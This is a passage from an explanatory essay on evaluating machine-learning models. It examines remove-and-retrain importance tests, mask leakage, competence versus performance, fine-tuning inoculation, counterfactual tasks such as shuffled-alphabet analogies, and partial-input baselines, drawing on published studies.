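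Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressors and give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model still uses age to correct the reading. If nothing else in the data can supply the correction, removing age lowers accuracy even after retraining, so an estimator scores better under ROAR for highlighting age, which is unrelated to the disease. They consider this a fault because people tend to read importance as a link with the disease, but age is a correct answer if the question is what the model uses.

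In both kinds of case, the ROAR score measures how well a given type of network, trained with a given procedure, can use the remaining features to make up for the removed ones. It does not measure how much the original model relied on the removed features.

### A different model

In 2019, a reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a related objection. People use importance maps to find out how an existing model makes its decisions, but ROAR trains many new models. The reviewer asked about a network that classifies handwritten digits by looking only at telltale pixels in the corner. An accurate importance map would highlight the corner. ROAR would remove it and train a new network, which would learn to read the digit, so accuracy would hardly change and the accurate map would get a bad score.

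The same applies to the hypothetical classifier that identifies the hospital from the metal token, although brightness would work equally well. Retraining without tokens would help a developer decide whether to crop them out, but a hospital already using the old classifier would learn little about how that classifier works.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but they argue that if accuracy falls further than it does under a random ranking, that is still good evidence about the original. This is reasonable when both networks have the same architecture and similar training, but it doesn't apply to cases like the corner pixels, where accuracy does not fall. A fall can also mislead, because the retrained network may lose accuracy from the removal of a feature that the original never used. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation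 Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that nothing guarantees that a trained network has learned to use every relevant feature.

### Redundant words and recursive ROAR

Redundancy is also a problem when the importance measure and the original model both work correctly. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great", and an accurate importance measure may rank it first. After "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked" and still classify the review correctly, so the measure appears to have failed.

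Hooker and colleagues expected this and proposed removing many different fractions of the features, so that a sharp drop in accuracy would show when the last of a redundant group had been removed. Madsen and colleagues recompute the importance scores after each round, a method they call recursive ROAR. They replace the top tenth of the words with a mask token, retrain the model, score the remaining words using the new model, and mask the most important of those as well. A good measure should pick out "liked" in the second round.

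On the 16-feature dataset, with the linear model's own weights as the importance scores, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal and plain ROAR did worse. The paper presents this as a success for recursion. The result also raises a problem for ROAR as a test of reliance, because a linear model's weights describe it completely, and ROAR still scored them below the ideal order.

On real text, Madsen and colleagues compared four importance measures on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an older type of network. No measure was best on every dataset. For RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three measures on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, but last on all three artificial reading puzzles. On long, highly repetitive medical notes about diabetes, the gradient counted as faithful only in the recursive version.

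If anything, recursion moves the test further from the original model, since each round explains a newer one. Madsen and colleagues state that their method evaluates an architecture and cannot evaluate a particular trained model. They also found a new kind of leak. If the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the negative label, then a "bad" left visible becomes a sign of a positive review. On one of the reading puzzles, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the words were masked.

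### Information in the shape of the holes

The same leak can occur in images, where the masked area may reveal what was removed. Suppose technicians at one hospital put the token in the left corner and those at another put it in the right. If an evaluator covers every token with a grey square and retrains the network, it can still identify the hospital from the square's position.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that records which pixels are gone, and *x′* the image after the evaluator has filled the holes. Then

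I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The last is the information the mask would add if the filled image were already known. When every hole is the same flat grey, the image reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and all the information in the shape counts toward the limit.

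A mask can reveal much about an image's class, even without any pixel values. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 from the masks alone. With masks from one estimator, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the missing pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the pattern.

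To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight estimators in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. A good estimator should do well on both, so the two rankings should agree. Their correlation was −0.01 with flat filling and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining matter less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one estimator from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

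Because ROAD keeps the original network, it also avoids the objection about testing a different model. But the case for skipping retraining is based on rankings of estimators, and an evaluator studying a single cue needs to know accurately how much performance drops. ROAD's filling method also suits scattered pixels better than solid objects. Averaging across a whole metal token would leave a smooth smear, which may stand out on an X-ray about as much as a grey square.

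### Two coins and a blurred map

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an importance map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Their example uses two fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label is the result of the first flip, and the second is irrelevant. A variable *Z*, equally likely to be 1 or 2, stands for the model and determines which coin the map ranks higher. The map is (2, 1) when *Z* is 1 and (1, 2) when *Z* is 2, so the map reveals *Z*.

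ROAR removes the higher-ranked coin by setting it to 0. When *Z* is 1, this removes the first coin, so a retrained model has to guess. When *Z* is 2, the first coin remains. Overall, the best possible model is right 75% of the time.

We can replace the map's two scores, A₁ and A₂, with A₁ + A₂ and A₁ + A₂ − ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The original scores always add up to 3, so the new map is always (3, 3 − ε) and contains no information about *Z*. It always ranks the first coin higher, so ROAR always removes the label. The best possible accuracy then drops to 50%, so the new map does better under ROAR than the original.

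The example is contrived. The processing step has no access to the coins, but its designer chose the right one to put on top. If it had put the second coin on top, the retrained model would always be right and the empty map would get the worst possible score. The proof needs only one such case, and this one shows that a map scores well on ROAR by matching where the information is in the data, whether or not it reflects the model.

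To look for the effect in practice, Song and colleagues blurred importance maps. Blurring uses only the map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. They tested nine kinds of map on three image datasets with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them and the average ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were very small. Better filling, as in ROAD, therefore does not solve the problem.

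There is an innocent explanation for part of this. Averaging a noisy measurement adds no information either, but it often gives a better estimate, and a blurred map may pick out the important region more reliably than a speckled one. That cannot explain another of their results, however, which used no importance maps at all. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained:

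| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that a network can use to infer what is missing. So an estimator can beat the usual random baseline simply by producing compact regions. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed seemed to remove whole objects. Two reviewers in 2019 had suggested testing a coarser estimator, and one warned that ROAR might be biased by the style of a map. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores. A random baseline with holes of the same shape would be a more direct check.

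### Later variants

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) offer another reason why ordinary estimators did worse than random. Many estimators give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence for some other class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels remain. These often lie on the object and can help a retrained network recognise it. In their example photograph of a kite, much of the bird is still visible after ROAR has removed 90% of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account, since squaring the scores, which removes the minus signs, made the three basic estimators slightly better than random.

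Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead and briefly fine-tuning only the network's last layer. This leaves most of the original network unchanged and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Under this test, Integrated Gradients came first in their small experiments, which they take as a good sign because theory led them to expect it. But that expectation is part of what an evaluation should test. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well for ResNet-50 but hardly better than random for a transformer.

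Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the model once on images with random holes, and then remove random parts of the highlighted region, never more than the model met in fine-tuning. Since the holes used for fine-tuning do not depend on any importance map, the model cannot learn to read the class from their shape. (*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar kind of fine-tuning for text.)

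To check their method, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to reasonable importance maps, creating a known order from best to worst. For maps from Grad-CAM, a coarse estimator, on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of 0.99 where −1 would be perfect. F-Fidelity scored −0.60 there and −1.00 on another dataset. A preference for compact regions would have favoured the clean maps, so something else must have outweighed it. Zheng and colleagues suspect leakage through the mask and possibly poor convergence in training.

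Researchers still use ROAR, partly because it deals directly with unfamiliar inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it "one of the more defensible" tests for this reason. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its estimator selected and then retraining lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%. It concludes that the estimator identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. That conclusion needs more support, given the results on blurring and random rectangles.

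Some of these problems disappear when every input loses the same features. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables of income and credit-card default data. It averages the importance scores over all the people in a table and removes the same columns for everyone. Because everyone has the same gaps, the gaps cannot reveal the answer. The columns also have no spatial layout that could favour compact regions. Redundancy between columns is still a problem.

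## When failure on an unfamiliar input counts as missing understanding

Retraining makes stripped inputs familiar, but the result describes a new model. Anyone who wants to learn about the existing model has to decide what its failure on an unfamiliar input shows. Hase and colleagues think that the usual worry about such inputs, the one that led Hooker and colleagues to ROAR, rests on a confusion. Their objection runs roughly like this:

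1. A removal test changes the input and leaves the trained model as it was.
2. Any change in the output therefore comes from the change in the input.
3. To ask what the model would have answered if stripped inputs had been familiar is to ask about a different model, one with different training data.
4. So for a single trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the fall.

The first three steps seem right, but the fourth goes too far. Whether a grey square lowered the score by hiding the metal token or by its own presence is a question about this model. Answering it doesn't require imagining another training history, because a patch placed elsewhere, like the one in the corner of Lotfinia and colleagues' X-rays, helps distinguish the two effects. The objection rules out one way of stating the worry, but relying on a cue is still different from being disturbed by the patch that hides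 it.

### Random seeds and untrained defaults

Hase and colleagues still think that removal tests on unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason:

1. People expect a measure of a feature's importance to reflect how the model learned to use that feature as evidence.
2. In training, a model has no data to learn from about inputs unlike any it met there.
3. Its output on such inputs therefore depends heavily on things that nobody meant to measure, such as the designer's settings and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.
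4. Removal tests use outputs of this kind.
5. So their results tell people something other than what people take them to mean.

They call such results "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model that someone fine-tunes to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. The evaluator measures a word's importance by swapping it for the mask token. Every stripped input is then identical, a lone mask token, and the dictionary has no entry for it. Suppose that two copies of the model, trained from different seeds, are both 95% confident that "great" is positive and that "awful" is negative. They differ only in their output for the mask token (the numbers are made up):

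| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the mask token | 50% positive | 90% positive |
| Fall in confidence when "great" is masked | 45 points | 5 points |
| Fall in confidence when "awful" is masked | 45 points | 85 points |

The copies treat both words identically, yet the test suggests that copy B hardly depends on "great". An accident of training produced the whole difference, as the argument implies. The damage is limited, though. Every positive word loses the same amount to the default, so the ranking among positive words is unchanged. The mask token also appeared constantly in BERT's pretraining inputs, so BERT's default is at least partly trained. Hase and colleagues count an input as off-distribution if it is unlike the fine-tuning data, but a symbol absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning would be a cleaner example.

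The bigger difficulty is that models extend what they have learned to new inputs, sometimes badly, so the distortion can come from learned associations as well as from gaps in learning. ResNet-50 tends to answer "crossword puzzle" when shown black squares, probably because it learned from photographs of crosswords, and training more copies from other seeds would not remove this tendency. The conclusion still holds in such cases, because an association between black squares and crosswords is not what people want to learn about the patch underneath.

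### Fair tests and robust understanding

This argument concerns explanations, and so reliance. Evaluators who draw conclusions about capability face a further dispute, over whether a failure counts against a model if its training never prepared it for the test. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, hold that it doesn't:

1. A failed test reveals a limitation of the model only if the training data gave it enough to work out the right answers.
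2. If the data leave those answers open, no learner could be sure of passing.
3. So before blaming the model, an evaluator has to show that the data were sufficient.

Geiger and colleagues give "sufficient" an exact meaning for tasks that break down into steps, such as a long sum. The steps form a tree, in which each operation takes the results of the operations below it. They imagine a very simple learner that is given the shape of the tree and memorises the correct result at every step of every training example. A training set is fair if this learner then gets the whole task right, which it will if the examples show every operation with every input that operation could receive.

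Their smallest example has eight logical sentences. The sign ¬ swaps true (T) and false (F), ε changes nothing, and ⇒ means "if ... then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

| Training sentence | Value | Test sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | T ⇒ ¬T | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T ⇒ εT | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | T | F ⇒ ¬F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | F ⇒ εF | T |

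The learner never sees T ⇒ ¬T in training. But it learns from the third training sentence that ¬T is F, and from the first that T ⇒ F is F, so it evaluates T ⇒ ¬T correctly. Without the third sentence, ¬ could equally be an operation that always gives T, and we could infer nothing about the learner from a failure on T ⇒ ¬T.

A test can be very hard even when it is fair, meaning that the training data contains enough information to solve the task. Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in a small artificial version of English. Standard neural networks failed on them, and missing data can't explain those failures. Only networks designed around the structure of the task scored well, and even those made mistakes.

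By this standard, most removal tests are unfair unless the model has trained on stripped inputs. But the standard depends on a learner that is given the shape of the tree in advance, and the same data might leave more answers possible for a learner without that help. It is also hard to apply to large language models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training text to check whether it was sufficient.

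On the opposing view, coping with the unfamiliar is part of what understanding means. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, consider the objection that models will obviously do better on what they saw most often. They reply that an ideal learner would form general abstractions, such as the concept of addition, and carry them over to new conditions. They compare this to physicists who use mathematics to make predictions about universes very different from ours. The argument might go:

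1. Understanding a task includes being able to apply what one has learned to unusual cases.
2. An unusual input that still contains what the answer requires is such a case.
3. Failing on it is therefore a gap in understanding, even if the training data explain the gap.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Geiger and colleagues want to know whether a type of network can learn something, so it matters to them whether the data were at fault. Someone who has to use one finished model has less reason to care. If a hospital's classifier fails on X-rays from a new scanner, it has a gap whether or not the training data caused it. The second argument requires that the input still contain what the answer depends on. That condition is its weak point for removal tests, because the evaluator has just taken out something the answer may require.

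### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it happens to do in a test, which the linguist Noam Chomsky called competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly.

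Removing an obstacle to performance can also help confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might be only because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

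Firestone calls for the same care in comparing people with machines. He discusses an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which people call a cat and many neural networks call an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images with mismatched textures, so that only shape could identify the object, and the networks classified by shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape all along, and "just didn't employ that humanlike strategy until their environment invited it".

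That reading seems too generous. The infants who stared at the floating object had not been taught about gravity between the two observations, whereas the networks that used shape had new training. Like ROAR's retrained models, those networks show what this kind of network can learn, not what the earlier networks could already do.

Some failures persist even after training. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes in an image were the same, and all did about as well as guessing, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. Firestone considers the usual reasons for discounting such a failure, such as blurry vision or an unfair choice of labels, finds that none applies, and concludes that the networks probably differ deeply from people on this task.

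For language models, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge. It is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They think that researchers apply the distinction lopsidedly, doubting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. (*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of whether people's mistakes should get an excuse that models' mistakes don't.)

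Millière and Rathkopf describe several obstacles that can hide a model's competence, including the form of the question. Hu and Frank asked language models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of false belief, where a model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability.

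A model may also fail because it has done too little computation. One experimental model can refine its internal state over many rounds before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about lamps made of glow sticks in jars, whose maker "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". One learned method can also interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier continued to lower their test scores until later training removed those answers.

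Judging competence under "ideal conditions" is difficult because enough help can make almost any failure disappear. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the cause of the failure. A failure is weak evidence about competence if it comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. This criterion doesn't give a clear answer for a blacked-out photograph, since the black squares pass through the same layers that recognise objects in ordinary pictures. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether the squares disrupt recognition itself or only the final choice of a label.

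### A reader without vowels and a driver without a view

Suppose an English speaker gets a page with the vowels deleted. "Th ct st n th mt" is easy to read, but "th bt" could be a bat, a boat or a boot. If the context doesn't settle which, no reader could be sure, so a wrong guess isn't evidence that the reader lacks understanding. Errors on words that the context does settle are harder to judge, because school taught the reader vocabulary and grammar but not how to restore vowels. Whether that counts as sufficient training depends on how much we expect a learner to work out alone. Geiger and colleagues' definition settles such questions by specifying a particular learner, but it is not obvious which learner to choose here.

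On the view that understanding includes coping with unfamiliar input, a reader who struggles with the easy words does have a gap, but the gap is in reading text of this kind. If the reader follows the page perfectly when someone reads it aloud, it would be a mistake to conclude that the reader doesn't understand English. The distinction between competence and performance fits this case well, because reading the page aloud removes the obstacle without changing the reader or the sentences.

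An evaluator who blacks out the only evidence of a tumour, and finds that the classifier misses it, is like someone who covers a driver's windscreen. The driver can no longer steer, and no training could help, because the driver can't see the road. The test shows that the driver relies on sight, as every good driver does, but nobody on either side of the debate would conclude that the driver can't drive.

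The driver's next action is more informative. A competent driver brakes, so one who keeps going at the same speed lacks part of the skill of driving. Likewise, a model that declines to answer a question about a missing X-ray does better than one that makes up a finding, even though neither can give the right answer.

Many image classifiers, however, can only output names of objects, so they can't decline to label an image. Zhou and Firestone tested how much this matters by showing people patterns of noise that networks had confidently labelled as things like "crossword puzzle". The patterns look meaningless, but when people had to choose from the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. A classifier may label a half-black photograph "crossword puzzle" partly because it has no better label available.

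### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Uncovering the windscreen works as a check because it leaves the driver unchanged. An evaluator who restores the cue has ended the removal test, so a different check is needed: give the model some practice with the unfamiliar inputs and see how fast it adapts. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compare this to exposing a patient to a small dose of a pathogen. They designed it for challenge datasets, which alter ordinary test questions in ways that hardly bother people but lower models' scores. The procedure is:

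1. Train a model on the original data, then measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set, where it does much worse.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when accuracy on held-out original examples has not improved for five passes.
3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Result of the extra training | Their interpretation | Example |
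|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original data lacked variety | An added "and true is true" |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Questions about quantities |

All three examples come from judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Liu and colleagues used two older networks, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence doesn't change the right answer, but it lowered accuracy considerably. After training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the loss. This suggests that most of the loss came from the phrase being unfamiliar.

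By contrast, practice on misspellings such as "ordets" for "orders" hardly helped either network, or a version of ESIM that could read individual letters. One of the questions about quantities paired "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" with the claim that he has less than 750 pounds. On these questions, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other network with 750, but both became substantially worse at the original task.

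Such a fast recovery invites an argument that the skill was there from the start:

1. A hundred examples are too few to teach a network to reason about numbers.
2. After a hundred examples, the network answers the questions correctly.
3. So it could already reason about numbers, and only had to get used to the format.

The argument assumes that answering correctly requires reasoning about numbers, but Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored over 80% on the questions. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". A hundred examples are plenty to learn this pattern from. The networks had probably picked up a few such rules, which would also explain why they got worse at the original task, where the rules don't hold.

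Something similar happened on a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 of these examples, a network called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, probably by learning to exploit the sentence's fixed position. ESIM's recovery on "and true is true" may also come from learning to skip those four words. This matters less, because ESIM's accuracy on ordinary pairs had already shown that it could judge the rest of the sentence. But it does mean that the recovery isn't good evidence that ESIM understands tautologies.

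A better check is to test the model after training on questions where the likely shortcuts fail. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) did something similar with language models trained on examples to answer "what if" questions about computer programs. The models were much less likely to follow the right reasoning steps on questions more complex than the training ones, which suggests that they had learned shallow patterns.

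A failure to recover is ambiguous too. The practice may have been too short, or the network might have learned from a different kind of training. There may also have been little accuracy to recover. ESIM's accuracy was only 2.5% lower before the practice on another of the challenge sets, which made the first sentence much longer.

If the X-ray classifier recovered quickly after inoculation, it might have adapted to the grey squares and gone back to evidence it was using before, or it might have switched from the token to the brightness of the film, which it had never used. An evaluator would need another test to tell these apart, such as checking whether changes in brightness affect the classifier's predictions before and after inoculation.

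### Checking that the model understood the change

Wu and colleagues tried to distinguish a lack of skill from the effect of unfamiliar input, without any further training. They took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each, keeping the reasoning as similar as they could. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. In that base, 27 + 14 is 42 instead of 41, because 7 + 4 makes one nine and two units. Other tasks used a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

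A model might fail these tasks only because it overlooked the new rule. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are much easier questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules. In the base 9 check, the model has to give the number that comes after a given one. The number after 8 is 10 in base 9, so a model that answers 9 is still using base 10. In one check for the altered Python, the model has to give item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in ordinary Python and "t" in the altered version.

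The models of early 2023, including GPT-4, did consistently worse under the changed rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 did worse even though it usually passed the comprehension checks. Showing it up to 16 worked sums narrowed the gap but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but relied partly on procedures tied to the usual version of each task.

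That conclusion assumes, first, that the changed task is no harder than the original. Wu and colleagues admit that this is hard to guarantee, since base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. The conclusion also assumes that a model that passes the check understands the rule well enough to use it. A model may give the right number after 8 in base 9 and still slip back into base 10 halfway through a sum. Whether this is a lapse of performance or a gap in understanding is the same dispute again. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in base 9 under time pressure, but would get the right answer if they had time to reason and revise.

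A failed check is also hard to interpret. The Python check is a small programming task, so a model could fail it because it programs poorly or because it missed a rule.

### Letter strings in shuffled alphabets

The longest argument over such tests has been about analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on most problems of this kind, and concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West suspected that the model was reciting training data, so they tested it with an invented alphabet.

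Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replacing the letters with symbols, and printing the new alphabet above each problem. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones and worst with symbols. On harder problems, where people also did poorly, the contrast was smaller.

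Following Wu and colleagues, they also checked whether the models understood the alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were less reliable with letters that had moved. So a failure to understand the new order doesn't explain the low scores, at least for GPT-4.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied with another explanation:

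1. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to convert letters into their positions, which requires counting.
2. Language models are bad at counting.
3. When GPT-4 can write and run code to find the positions, it does about as well as people.
4. So its earlier failures came from counting and not from an inability to reason by analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the first premise. In the alphabet that Webb and colleagues used, "n" comes right after "t" and "s" right after "c". Told that "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", a solver can turn "p d i c" into "p d i s" without knowing that "c" is the 24th letter. Millière and Rathkopf side partly with Webb and colleagues. They point out that a solver still has to keep track of how many steps to take, and that people can look back at the alphabet as they count. Their argument seems reasonable for the problems that skip a letter, which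 Webb and colleagues included, but less convincing for single steps, which GPT-4 handled almost perfectly in the comprehension check.

The experiment behind the third premise also changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. They also repeated a question when the version with code refused to answer. Some of the improvement may come from the extra room to reason, which would still remove an obstacle, but a different one from the inability to count.

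Running code also makes the problem familiar again. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's examples, it turns the letters into "5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9", a pattern that appears many times in any model's training data. This conversion would therefore help even if GPT-4 had been relying on similarity to its training data, as the critics suspected. But GPT-4 converted the problem without being told to, and finding a familiar problem inside a strange one is a large part of reasoning by analogy. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve these problems with a tool, but it does not show why GPT-4 failed without one.

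Lewis and Mitchell report another result that counting doesn't obviously explain. In a grid of digits with one missing, they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed its score, so unfamiliarity alone was not the problem. One possible reason is that when the gap is in the last corner, the answer comes next in the text, and language models learn to continue text in pretraining.

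### Newer models

These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. They come from models from 2022 to early 2024, many of which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Later discussions have often relied on them anyway. The 2026 review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still discusses letter strings using the results of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

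*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that small models still had trouble with changed rules. It tested models with 3 and 7 billion weights after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When questions replaced a familiar fact or rule with an invented one, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper reports that the models went back to the usual rule in their written reasoning, which is a kind of evidence Lewis and Mitchell didn't have.

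*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet, with worked examples. With two examples, the models mostly solved problems that move the last letter one step forward. Moving the first letter one step back was much harder. On those problems, a Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it got the unchanged last letter right every time. Since models can fail at this operation in the ordinary alphabet, a failure in a shuffled alphabet would not show that the shuffling caused it. An evaluator also needs the ordinary-alphabet score for each operation separately.

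None of this shows how the largest current models would perform. Millière and Rathkopf note that a model that fails a problem can solve it when given more room to reason, so a low score with little room to reason is weak evidence that the model lacks the competence.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a more direct way to separate a skill from what it depends on, for models that handle both images and text. It defines a model's capability on a task *X* as

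Cap(X; a) = P(X is correct | do(prerequisites = a))

where "do" means that the evaluator sets the prerequisites by hand. The evaluator measures the model three times: with nothing added, with the correct answers to the prerequisite questions, and with false ones. For letter strings, the prompt could state that "n" follows "t" and "s" follows "c". If the model then solved the analogy, its trouble had probably been with finding or using the neighbours. If it still failed, counting could not be the explanation. Giving it false neighbours would show whether it used the information in the prompt or went back to the alphabet it knew.

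## What it shows when a model succeeds without the cue

In a partial-input test, an evaluator withholds a part of the input that the answer seems to require, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray. Whether a high score shows that the model never uses the missing part depends a lot on which model was tested.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual partial-input baseline, in which the evaluator keeps part of the input, deletes the rest from every training and test example, then trains a new model from scratch on what is left and tests it. The other version uses a model already trained on whole inputs and withholds part of the input only at test time. ROAR and plain removal differ in a similar way. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*,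 point out that testing the new model shows only whether the remaining part predicts the answer, while the existing model may react to the missing input because it is unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar inputs are less of a worry when a model scores high without the cue, because they can easily cause a wrong answer but will rarely lead the model to the right one. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, a model for images and text, did worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it builds on, and was more overconfident. Some of the difference may come from LLaVA's extra training rather than the missing image. But if a missing image makes a model any worse at using the text, its score without the image underestimates how much the text reveals about the answer.

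### Hypotheses without premises

The classic partial-input tests come from language inference, the sentence-pair task in SNLI. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis such as "A boy is crying" without knowing the premise.

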